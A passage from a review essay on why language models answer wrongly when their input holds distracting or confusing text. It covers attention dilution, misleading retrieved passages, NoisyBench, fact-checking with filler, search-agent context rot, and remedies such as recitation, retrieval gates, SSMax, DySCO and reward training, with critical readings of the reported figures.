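The larger number of documents accounts for less than half of the decline. Gollapudi and colleagues expressed the decline as a change in odds, the ratio of attention on the right document to attention on all the others. The odds fell by a factor of about 2,800, or 7.94 nats. Twenty times as many equally strong competing documents would lower the odds by ln 20, or 3.00 nats. The other 4.94 nats came from a fall in the right document's score relative to the rest. Its highest score dropped from 25.3 to 13.9.

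The simple formula cannot explain such a fall, because it keeps the gaps constant. The fall probably comes from the query. This model processes each document separately, so a document's keys barely depend on how many others there are. The query, however, is built by earlier layers from the question and the whole collection. If those layers attend to the wrong documents, the query they produce may match the right document less well, and dilution could then compound from layer to layer.

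Some attention heads still ranked the right document first when the model failed to name it. At 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads ranked it first for 33% of the questions, but the model named it for only 18.8%. At 10,000 documents, the figures were 8% and 0.2%. One row of the paper's main results table gives nearly 100% for the same measure at every size, which contradicts these figures and the paper's discussion of them.

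The experiment does not isolate length, because the larger collections were also more confusing. At each size, all 400 test questions shared one collection, which included their 400 right documents. The other documents were chosen to resemble the right ones. The smallest collection had 100 of these, or about one for every four questions, and the largest had 9,600, or 24 for each question.

Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, also did worse as the collection grew. Gollapudi and colleagues take this as a sign that the collapse is not specific to their model. But an embedding model that compared the question with each document separately declined almost as much.

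| Documents | Gemini 3 Flash | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 52.0% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 16.2% | 20.2% |

The embedding model never attends to several documents at once, so other documents cannot dilute its attention. Its decline must come from the growing number of similar documents, which may also explain most of Gemini's decline. The small model's drop to 0.2% is much larger, so dilution is a more convincing explanation there, although that model was reading about 40 times as many documents as in training.

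### Changing attention directly

None of these measurements shows whether low attention causes errors or merely accompanies them. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the attention weights while a model answered. They gave Llama-3.2-3B questions with 20 documents each, only one of which was known to contain the answer, and identified the heads that attended most to that document.

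Before any change, the top head gave the right document 29% of its attention on average and the most distracting other document 12.5% when the model answered correctly. When the model answered wrongly, the figures were about 11% and 20%. The wrong answers counted were all to questions the model could answer from the right document alone.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the right document's attention mass *m* with *m*^τ and rescaled the other weights so the total stayed at 1. With τ = 0.1, a mass of 0.21 becomes 0.86. A τ above 1 lowers the mass.

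| Documents and attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 20 documents, no change | 59% |
| All 20, attention on the right one raised in 20 heads | 91.6% |
| All 20, attention on the right one lowered in 20 heads | 32.0% |
| The right document alone | 84.7% |
| The 19 other documents | 27.6% |

Lowering attention in just 20 of the 672 heads was almost as harmful as removing the right document. The choice of heads mattered, since raising attention in fewer than 20 randomly chosen heads, with τ = 0.3, improved accuracy by less than 0.3%. These results are strong evidence that attention in particular heads affects the answer, at least for a small model and a fairly short input.

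The gain from raising attention is harder to interpret. Accuracy reached 91.6%, higher than with the right document alone, so the change did more than cancel the distraction. Strengthening one document also identified for the model where the answer was, which a user normally cannot do. Extending the same strong increase to 600 heads left accuracy below the original 59%.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained fixed adjustments to the heads' queries and keys to increase attention on relevant text in general, without marking the right document. These adjustments, which they call focus directions, raised accuracy on new questions from 59.4% to 67.1%.

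The extra attention came mainly from the start of the input. Many heads put spare attention on the first tokens, which researchers call an attention sink. Attention on the wrong documents did not fall and sometimes rose slightly. Under a stronger adjustment, the most distracting document gained attention faster than the right one, and at the highest setting accuracy fell to 45.8%.

The effect on longer inputs was mixed. Focus directions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on one needle test from 48% to 63% at 64,000 tokens, but average scores over a broad set of tasks hardly changed, and Llama-3.2-3B's average fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each task may need its own directions, since the relevant text depends on the task.

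Changing the attention weights can also disrupt a model in ways that the share of attention does not capture. When Gao and colleagues sharpened attention in Llama-3.1-8B by dividing every score by 0.9, accuracy fell, even though the formula predicts that the evidence should get more attention.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) provides cruder evidence from many more models. The researchers gave each model a text followed by a multiple-choice question, and blocked all attention from the answer options to the text. Average accuracy across 21 models fell from 69% to 42%, with similar drops in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models therefore depend on this attention for much of their accuracy, but blocking all of it shows little about what happens when confusing facts take only part of it.

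### Errors that attention on the evidence does not explain

Some errors occur even when no other text competes for attention. Qwen2.5-1.5B still lost accuracy when Liu hid the filler so that it could take no attention from the evidence. Liu blames the gap in position numbers, which might still affect the attention scores.

In other cases, a model has access to the right information but fails to use it. In tests by Du and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B could copy exam problems that it no longer answered correctly. GPT-4.1's errors about fictional castles are more direct evidence of this, because it cited the correct record in the same reply as the wrong answer.

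Low attention on the evidence also does not determine which wrong answer a model gives. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examines what happens inside five models when irrelevant text comes before a question. The text drew attention in the heads studied, but in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, nearly all of that attention could have gone to the first token, the usual attention sink.

Even so, internal support for the distractor's answer rose, including when compared with neutral filler of exactly the same length. Support for the right answer fell less consistently, and in that comparison the drop held up only for long texts in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL. A distractor can therefore increase support for its own answer without greatly reducing support for the right one. Measuring attention only on the evidence would not detect this.

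*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) follows a similar contest through a model's layers. The researchers named a footballer's old club in the prompt and asked for the current one, with or without the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page. They then translated the model's internal state at each layer into the words it made most likely.

When Qwen3-8B failed despite having the page, the current club led early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. The evidence had reached the model's internal calculations but did not determine its answer. In the failures of all three models tested, the page raised support for the current club, though less than when the model answered correctly. It reduced support for the old club much less, and not at all in Gemma 4 31B.

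## Retrieved documents, chat histories and agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote or selected the misleading text, but in ordinary use it gets into the input by accident. A search may return last year's accounts along with this year's, or an agent (a model that works in many steps with tools such as web search) may read fifty pages without finding anything useful. Models are also less accurate in tests closer to these conditions, but few of these tests can separate the effect of misleading text from the effect of a longer input.

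### Wrong passages that fool the search engine

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds the passages in a document collection that best match the user's question and adds them to the model's input. The model then uses these passages to respond, though they may not contain the answer.

A better search engine finds the right passage more often, but the wrong passages it returns can be more misleading. A crude engine may return a passage only because it shares a word with the question. When a good engine returns a wrong passage, the passage usually looks like an answer, and the model may also mistake it for one.

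Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this with Wikipedia passages and questions from four public sets. They gave a model one question and one passage without the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not answer the question. The score for the passage is

distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model replies "NO-RESPONSE".

Wrong passages near the top of the search results scored higher on average than those further down. Reranking the results raised the average score of the wrong passages in the top positions.

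The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of misleading passages. Those that only discussed a related topic had the lowest scores, while those that gave a wrong answer as a possibility had the highest on average. One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. One passage Claude wrote for it mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* but describes the connection as a popular misconception. It still scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, compared with 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. When Falcon-3-3B received the right passage followed by this one, it named the wrong film.

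The models largely agreed on which passages were more misleading, even though their scores for a single passage could differ this much. To measure the effect on accuracy, Amiraz and colleagues paired the right passage with either a weak distractor (score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with the right passage alone, and the percentage points lost with each kind of distractor, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

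| Model | Right passage only | Lost with a weak distractor | Lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Hard distractors lowered every model's score at least twice as much as weak ones did. Both kinds add one passage to a short input, so most of the larger loss probably comes from the passage's content rather than the added length. The three smallest models lost about 11 points each and the largest lost 6, so greater size reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

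The hard distractors were passages that had already misled a model when given to it alone, so these losses are not typical of every wrong search result. The scoring may also hide some confusion, because it accepts any reply that contains the right answer, even one that names both films.

### Figures from the wrong year

Financial records naturally contain confusing facts. The same line appears in each year's statement with a different number, and only the date shows which one answers the question. In *FinRank*, Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) point out that similar facts also recur across sections of a company's filing and across comparable companies, so even a correct number can come from the wrong evidence. Their benchmark has 1,185 questions about 22 companies and checks whether a system finds the right passage.

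Ben Faircloth of the software company Seekr tested models on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Sugue (2026) reports the results in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*.

| Input | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| The right statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The right statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

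With 80 questions, the first drop amounts to eight more wrong answers for Llama and four for Qwen. A difference of four could easily be due to chance. The extra statements also made the input longer, and the test did not include a run with unrelated statements of the same length.

The scores in the last row are much lower mostly because the search engine often selected the wrong record. They also cover only the questions that the models answered, so they are not fully comparable with the rows above. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* tested web-searching models on questions about BBC news and also found that failed retrieval was the most common cause of error, at 38.8%. The second most common cause was a source on the right topic whose details did not answer the question correctly.

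Seekr used attribution, which traces the source that shaped an answer, to identify cases where the model had the right statement but relied on another. Seekr's *The Hallucination Tax* recommends that businesses require attribution and presents the company's own product as the way to get it, so the company has a commercial interest in this finding.

### Eleven datasets with unwanted text

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, takes 2,766 examples from 11 existing datasets and presents each one in four ways:

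- without added text
- with a random document
- with a random chat history from a collection of real conversations
- with a hard distractor that a language model wrote for that question

They removed examples in which the added text helped solve the problem. The next table shows how much of its average score each model lost. The last column uses a plain average of the paper's scores instead of the paper's harmonic mean.

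| Model | Random document | Random chat | Hard distractor | Hard distractor, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% | 45% |

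Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38%, and only one small model lost 80%, although the paper's introduction reports losses of up to 80% in leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The harmonic mean exaggerates even that model's loss. It divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single score near zero can pull the average down. The small model's score on one tool-use dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Without that dataset, its harmonic mean would have fallen by 51%. The other six models lost between 30% and 44% by the paper's measure, which is still a large drop.

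The losses also depend on the task. The table below gives the seven models' average score without added text and the points lost with each kind of added text, again calculated from the paper's scores. It leaves out two datasets about whether models express self-awareness or a wish to survive, because they do not test facts.

| Dataset | Score without added text | Random document | Random chat | Hard distractor |
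|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA (search questions) | 56.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 13.9 |
| MultihopRAG (multi-hop) | 74.5 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 34.2 |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 77.0 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 39.8 |
| BBEH-Mini (mixed reasoning) | 45.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 17.4 |
| AIME 2025 (olympiad maths) | 72.8 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 13.4 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 70.1 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 89.0 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 28.9 |
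| TauBench, retail (tool use) | 55.2 | 11.0 | 21.5 | 34.6 |
| TauBench, airline (tool use) | 47.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Hard distractors did the most damage on multi-hop questions and on the retail tasks, where a model uses tools to handle customers' requests. On the science questions, however, a random document lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 66.7 to 39.9, while a hard distractor lowered it only to 60.7.

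The averages combine very different results from individual models. On MultihopRAG, five models fell to 33 or below with hard distractors, while gpt-oss-120b dropped only from 77.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-R1 from 70.0 to 63.3. Some of the lowest scores may depend on the exact version of a model. The paper reports 28.0 for Qwen3-30B on this dataset with hard distractors, but in a training experiment it reports 61.0 under the same condition before training.

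On the bias questions, random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 90.0 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 87.0. Hard distractors lowered the scores to 60.5 and 33.7. Lee and colleagues argue that random, harmless text is enough to undermine a model's safety training, but the scores they cite as evidence are the ones with hard distractors.

### More reasoning and more tools

To see what makes a distractor harmful, Lee and colleagues sorted the distractors into five groups by their similarity to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the extra reasoning seems to come from what the distractors contain, perhaps because the models keep checking whether they are relevant.

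The researchers describe this as an inverse scaling trend, in which more computation at answer time gives worse results. However, they observed how long the models reasoned rather than controlling it, so a similar distractor could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, even if the reasoning itself does no harm. Testing the claim would require running the same questions and distractors with different limits on reasoning.

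By contrast, Rodionov and colleagues found that models produced shorter reasoning when they put Shakespeare's plays before a problem. The two results are compatible if models reason only briefly about plainly irrelevant text but longer about text that might matter. Accuracy fell in both cases, so the length of the reasoning alone does not show whether a model handled the added text well.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues increased the number of hard distractors from zero to ten. The models' uncertainty, measured by how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens, rose steadily. Users might be able to treat high uncertainty as a warning, but the experiment did not test whether uncertainty could identify individual wrong answers.

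When Lee and colleagues turned the models into agents with a search tool and a calculator, the agents did better than the plain models on clean questions but worse with any of the three kinds of added text. The researchers suggest that agents rely too readily on tool output and that early mistakes affect later steps. Contaminated text may also lead an agent to search again and collect additional irrelevant material.

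### Fact-checking among unrelated text

In fact-checking, a model receives a claim with evidence and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes it. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested five open models on three sets of claims. They placed the evidence at 11 positions in inputs of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. They filled the rest of each input with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, so the experiment measures the effects of length and position, not of misleading facts.

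Accuracy generally fell as the input grew, and was higher when the evidence was at the beginning or end than in between. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on FEVEROUS, a set with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. The last two columns are for evidence exactly halfway through the filler, with the best and worst of the four lengths in brackets.

| Model | Claim only | Claim and evidence | Evidence halfway, best | Evidence halfway, worst |
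|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 76 | 53 (4,000) | 46 (8,000) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 82 | 63 (2,000) | 52 (16,000) |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 81 | 69 (16,000) | 55 (4,000) |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 82 | 83 (16,000) | 76 (4,000) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62 | 82 | 83 (2,000) | 71 (8,000) |

At their worst input lengths, the three small models scored lower with the evidence than without it. They scored about 60% from memory, but close to chance when the evidence was in the middle of an article about llamas.

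The decline was uneven, with both Qwen3 models reaching their lowest average accuracy at 4,000 tokens and partly recovering at 8,000. Qwen3-32B was the most stable model overall, and it was more accurate at 16,000 tokens than at 4,000 when the evidence was halfway through the input. Length alone cannot explain the dip and recovery, and Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the way these models divide attention or the input lengths they were trained on may contribute.

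The results also varied with the set of claims, and ClimateFEVER, which covers climate change, was the most sensitive. Qwen2.5-7B judged 75% of the ClimateFEVER claims correctly without evidence and 79% with it, but only 33% to 44% when the evidence was four-fifths of the way through the filler. One verdict is more common than the other in this set, so a score as low as 33% could mean that the model gave the less common verdict to most claims regardless of the evidence.

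### Searches that end too early

A search agent lengthens its own input with each query it runs and each page it opens. Much of the added text is related to the question but useless for answering it. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this process in four large open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. They used three sets of difficult search questions and let each agent take up to 100 turns. Two of the sets involve the live web, while the third, BrowseComp-Plus, uses a fixed collection of documents.

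The researchers recorded whether each answer was right and how each search ended. They call a search inconclusive if the agent gives up, or if it gives a wrong answer but reports that it could not confirm every detail. The table covers the two models with full figures. The share of confident wrong answers is 100 minus the sum of the other three columns.

| Model and test | Correct | Inconclusive | Confident but wrong | No answer |
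|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp | 33.8% | 58.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp-Plus | 65.6% | 26.0% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| GLM-4.7, xbench-DeepSearch | 56.0% | 17.0% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, BrowseComp | 35.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, BrowseComp-Plus | 72.0% | 23.6% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, xbench-DeepSearch | 56.2% | 20.4% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

On the two BrowseComp tests, most failures were inconclusive and came long before the context window was full. Such failures are less dangerous than copying a distractor's answer, if the user reads the agent's doubts. On xbench-DeepSearch, however, confident errors were more common.

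Even on questions that a model answered correctly in at least four of five attempts, its few failures were often inconclusive, so difficulty alone does not explain these failures. Asking the agent to continue, up to twice per search, lowered the inconclusive rate by at most 0.4 points. Shortening the accumulated history had a much larger effect.

Xia and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of length and content. They labelled each step of a search by whether the agent was making progress, and calculated the share of steps without progress. Searches with a higher share were generally more likely to end inconclusively than others of similar length. Longer searches were also more likely to end inconclusively than shorter ones with a similar share.

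This is still weaker evidence than an experiment at a fixed length, because harder questions could lead to longer searches, more failed steps and more wrong answers. A longer search with the same share of failed steps also contains more failed steps, so the apparent effect of length could come from the number of failed steps.

### Which tasks suffer most

The studies cover several kinds of task, and their losses range widely.

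| Task | Added text | Points lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fact recall | One hard distractor | 6 to 11.5 | Amiraz and colleagues |
| Looking up financial figures | Statements from other years | 5 to 10 | Sugue |
| Multi-hop questions | One hard distractor | 34 to 40 | Lee and colleagues |
| Tool use | One hard distractor | 10 to 35 | Lee and colleagues |
| Fact-checking, evidence halfway | Neutral filler, worst length | 6 to 30 | Bernardelle and colleagues |

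The first two rows and the last give the range across models, while the middle two give the range across datasets after averaging over seven models, so the rows do not form a ranking. The fact-checking row involves no misleading facts. Its range is for the least favourable length, and losses were generally smaller when the evidence was at the beginning or end.

NoisyBench allows a closer comparison because the same models attempted every task. But its hard distractors were written separately for each question, and those for multi-hop questions may have been more misleading. Its random documents came from one collection for all the tasks, and the losses they caused were much more similar across tasks. Scores on the two multi-hop datasets fell by about 8 and 9 points, less than on the maths and science questions. Multi-hop questions therefore do not seem unusually sensitive to added text in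 general, although well-made distractors can greatly lower scores on them. Confusing facts caused no consistent loss on LV-Eval's multi-hop questions, which is a further reason not to generalize.

Tool use is also hard to compare with the other tasks because TauBench gives credit only if a model succeeds in every repeat of a task, whereas the other datasets in NoisyBench accept one success among several attempts. With more than one attempt, an occasional failure lowers the score more on TauBench. The drop caused by hard distractors also differed by 24 points between the retail and airline tasks, so neither represents tool use in general.

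None of these comparisons settles how the harm from misleading facts changes with length. Amiraz and colleagues measured the losses in the table with only one or two passages in the input, and Bernardelle and colleagues varied the length but added nothing misleading. In search agents, the amount of misleading material grows with length. Seekr's test could separate their effects with little extra work by replacing the other years' statements with equally long ones on unrelated subjects and running both versions in longer files as well.

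## What reduces the damage

Researchers have tried to reduce these losses by shortening the text before the model answers, changing how the model spreads its attention, and training the model on inputs that contain misleading text. Each remedy also tests an explanation of the errors. For example, if diluted attention causes them, restoring attention to the evidence should correct them. Most remedies raise accuracy, but in several of the tests the other text barely resembled the evidence.

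### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues blamed part of the loss on length itself, so their remedy shortens the prompt. The model first copies out everything in the input that bears on the question. It then answers from a new prompt that contains only the copied text and the question.

The test used Mistral-7B and school maths problems, with Paul Graham's essays placed between the evidence and the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

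| Tokens of essays | Direct answer | Recite, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| 3,750 | 49.3 | 71.4 |
| 15,000 | 41.6 | 69.1 |
| 26,250 | 35.5 | 66.7 |

The longest filler lowered the model's score by 35 points when it answered directly and by fewer than 10 when it recited first. Reciting also raised the score by almost six points when there was no filler to remove, so part of the benefit has another cause. The result cannot show whether length or distraction caused the drop, because the new prompt removes both.

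GPT-4o gained less on two question sets from RULER. On the harder one, which is based on HotpotQA, reciting raised its score from 71.2 to 73.2 at 4,000 tokens, from 68.4 to 72.4 at 32,000, and from 63.2 to 65.4 at 128,000. Reciting helped at every length but only reduced the overall decline from 8.0 points to 7.8, perhaps because the model recited the right passages less reliably from the longest inputs.

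The method fails if the model cannot find the evidence. Du and colleagues give no RULER results for open models, because failed recitations made those models score lower than they did when answering directly.

If the model copies both the evidence and the confusing fact, it can compare them in a short prompt, which even fairly small models did well in MISLEADQA. If it copies only the confusing fact, the second step has no evidence to correct the mistake. Neither experiment inserted confusing facts, so they do not show which case is more common.

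### Filtering the passages

A search program, rather than the model, can select the relevant text. Ghaffari and colleagues tested such a filter, which they call a retrieval gate, on GPT-4.1. They used 100 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, each with two supporting paragraphs, and added other paragraphs until the input reached one of seven lengths between 4,000 and 512,000 tokens. The gate ranked the paragraphs by keyword match with the question, kept the 16 highest-ranked, and restored their original order.

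Their theorem predicts a trade-off. If the gate reduces the number of competitors from *N* to *K* but loses evidence in a share η of cases, the upper limit on accuracy becomes

accuracy ≤ η + *a* + (1 − *a*) × Φ(*b*/σ)^*K*,

where the other symbols have the same meaning as before. A small *K* reduces competition but usually raises η. In the table, recall is the percentage of questions for which the gate kept both supporting paragraphs, which is 100 minus η as a percentage.

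| Length | Paragraphs in the full text | Recall with 16 kept | Correct, full text | Correct, 16 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 29 | 94% | 66% | 64% |
| 32,000 | 232 | 92% | 65% | 65% |
| 128,000 | 930 | 86% | 59% | 64% |
| 256,000 | 1,857 | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| 512,000 | 3,711 | 79% | 57% | 59% |

Up to 32,000 tokens, the model did about as well with the full text as it did at 4,000, so there was no loss for the gate to reduce. At 512,000 tokens, the gate raised the number of correct answers slightly, from 57 to 59 out of 100. Correct answers rose from 47 to 56 among the 79 questions for which the gate kept both paragraphs, but fell from 10 to 3 among the other 21.

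When Ghaffari and colleagues kept more paragraphs (64, 128 and 192 at the three longest input lengths), recall of the evidence rose back to 93% or 94%. At 512,000 tokens, accuracy then reached 64%, seven points higher than with the full text, though with 100 questions that gain could be due to chance. The gate shortened the input to about 25,000 tokens, so each answer also took much less computation.

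From these numbers, a gate seems unable to hold the number of competitors constant as documents grow. The 16 paragraphs it kept at 32,000 tokens were about 7% of the total, and its larger selections were between 5% and 7%. To maintain recall above 90%, the gate had to keep more paragraphs almost in proportion to the length of the input.

The test also provides little evidence about confusing facts. A keyword search removes text that shares few words with the question, so a sentence written to imitate the evidence would rank near the top and probably be kept. Gao and colleagues found that removing related passages was clearly better than removing random ones only when few related passages remained, and a keyword search is unlikely to remove enough of them to reach that point.

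A program can shorten a search agent's accumulated history during the search. This reduced inconclusive searches in tests by Xia and colleagues, but it carries the same risk as the gate, since a deleted page may contain the evidence.

Lee and colleagues tested three methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its prompt or keeps notes from earlier tasks. None noticeably improved accuracy when the input contained distractors. The methods removed only part of the unwanted text, sometimes discarded information the task required, and relied on a model that the same distractors could mislead.

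### Sharpening attention

Other remedies change the attention calculation instead of the text. The simplest divides every attention score by a temperature below 1 before softmax. This widens the gaps between scores and should move attention toward the evidence if the evidence has the highest score.

Lowering the temperature to 0.9 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at every share of related passages that Gao and colleagues tested. They suggest that the change disrupts a model trained at a temperature of 1. The expected benefit was also small. With the score gaps used earlier, and related passages making up a tenth of a text 1,000 times as long as the evidence, the attention formula predicts that attention on the evidence would rise only from 0.11 to 0.14.

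Gao and colleagues conclude that simple changes at answer time cannot remove the effect, but later results for the same model show that such changes can help on some tasks. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned the temperature separately for shorter and longer inputs. At 128,000 tokens, this uniform sharpening raised Llama-3.1-8B's HotpotQA score from 46 to 51 but lowered its score on a multiple-choice test from 61 to 56. A setting that helps on one task may therefore hurt on another.

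### Scaling attention with length

A fixed temperature sharpens attention equally in short and long inputs, although dilution gets worse with length. Gollapudi and colleagues used a method called SSMax, which multiplies each score by *s* ln *N*, where *N* is the number of documents and *s* is a number the model learns. Suppose the evidence scores Δ higher than each of *N* equally strong competitors. Its attention mass is then

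1 / (1 + *N*^(1 − *s*Δ)).

If *s*Δ is greater than 1, attention on the evidence rises as documents are added. For example, with *s* = 0.43 and Δ = 3, it rises from 0.86 with 500 competitors to 0.94 with 10,000. Under ordinary softmax, attention on evidence with a lead of 8 also starts at 0.86 but falls to 0.23.

SSMax cannot correct a wrong ranking. If a confusing fact scores as high as the evidence, the two still receive equal attention, and if it scores higher, scaling increases its advantage. SSMax should therefore help most when many lower-scoring documents together draw attention away from the right one.

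Gollapudi and colleagues also tried limiting the number of documents. The lower layers of their small model read the whole collection. The model then uses the attention scores in layer 16 to select the 256 most promising documents, and only those take part in attention from layer 17 on. This resembles a retrieval gate, but the model makes the selection without a separate search program.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 10,000 documents. MS MARCO contains web search questions, and LIMIT contains questions about short biographies. The last row shows results for the embedding model from the earlier comparison. Dilution cannot affect this model.

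| Version | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | LIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| SSMax | 16.5 | 56.8 | 1.3 |
| Best 256 documents | 18.8 | 78.5 | – |
| Both | 20.5 | 72.5 | 13.5 |
| Embedding model | 20.2 | 79.5 | 2.9 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some of these results, such as 20.0 instead of 20.5. A third change, which added a learned constant to the softmax denominator, raised the MS MARCO score only to 2.5, because the constant stays fixed while the rest of the denominator grows with every document.

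The gains are good evidence that dilution caused much of the original collapse. But even with both changes, the model's MS MARCO score fell as far between 500 and 10,000 documents as the embedding model's did, so the remaining decline probably comes from the similar documents themselves.

Besides reducing dilution, selecting 256 documents may help because the model's upper layers then process the same number of documents as they did in training.

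These methods have drawbacks. Gollapudi and colleagues trained the model specifically to name the right document, and this training weakened its general abilities. Storing a collection in the model's working memory also takes roughly a thousand times as much space as an index for an embedding model.

### Raising attention on selected words

Ye and colleagues propose DySCO, a method that works on existing models without further training. It is based on tests in which Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a list of connections. The model's accuracy on single steps fell from more than 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. At most steps, its retrieval heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5%, but gave it much less attention.

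Before generating each token, DySCO runs the model partway to see where its retrieval heads attend. It selects the smallest set of tokens that receives about 95% of their attention, up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens. It then runs the whole model with the number ln β added to the scores of the selected tokens in every head. If those tokens had an attention mass of *m*, they now have

β*m* / (β*m* + 1 − *m*).

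With β = 2, a mass of 0.20 becomes 0.33. DySCO repeats the selection for every new token because the relevant text can change from one reasoning step to the next.

The table gives the percentage of correct paths. Every connection has the same form as the evidence, so the list is mostly confusing facts.

| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 32 | 21 |
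| With uniform sharpening | 82 | 40 | 19 |
| With DySCO | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 19 | 1 |
| With uniform sharpening | 59 | 25 | 2 |
| With DySCO | 65 | 33 | 2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 19 at 16,000 tokens without DySCO and 33 with it. The gain was much smaller when DySCO used random heads instead of retrieval heads (20) or selected the tokens once and kept that selection (23). These results support the idea that retrieval heads often find relevant text even when the model fails to use it.

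At 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score on MRCR by 3.5 points, a relative gain of 22%. It also raised the model's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of questions about realistic long texts. The MRCR result may overstate the gain, because Ye and colleagues chose the method's settings using that test. LongBench v2 provides more independent evidence, but its questions do not isolate the effect of similar statements.

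If DySCO selects both the evidence and a confusing fact, it multiplies their attention weights by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same. DySCO can shift attention away from filler, but the choice between two similar statements still depends on the model's original scores. Other ways of raising attention have the same weakness.

The extra partial run adds about 60% to the computation for each generated token. Reading a long input takes far more computation than writing a short answer, so Ye and colleagues estimate that total computation increases by 4% to 6% for an 8,000-token answer to a 128,000-token input. The method also slows generation and requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies do not normally provide for commercial models.

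### Rewarding the right evidence

Models can be trained to reject misleading text without a separate filter. Lee and colleagues compared several approaches on three of the models in NoisyBench. They built a training set in which questions came with distractors, helpful hints, both or neither.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produced its own answers and another model rewarded the correct ones. A third version added a reward, which Lee and colleagues call rationale-aware, when the model copied or paraphrased the helpful part of the input in its reasoning.

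The table gives average scores with hard distractors on the nine datasets that have no questions about self-awareness or survival. These are simple averages of the paper's scores.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27.4 | 22.5 | 45.1 |
| Different prompt | 28.4 | 22.3 | 47.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.7 | 24.3 | 30.2 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.8 | 31.0 | 46.1 |
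| Reward for answer and evidence | 34.2 | 32.9 | 48.1 |

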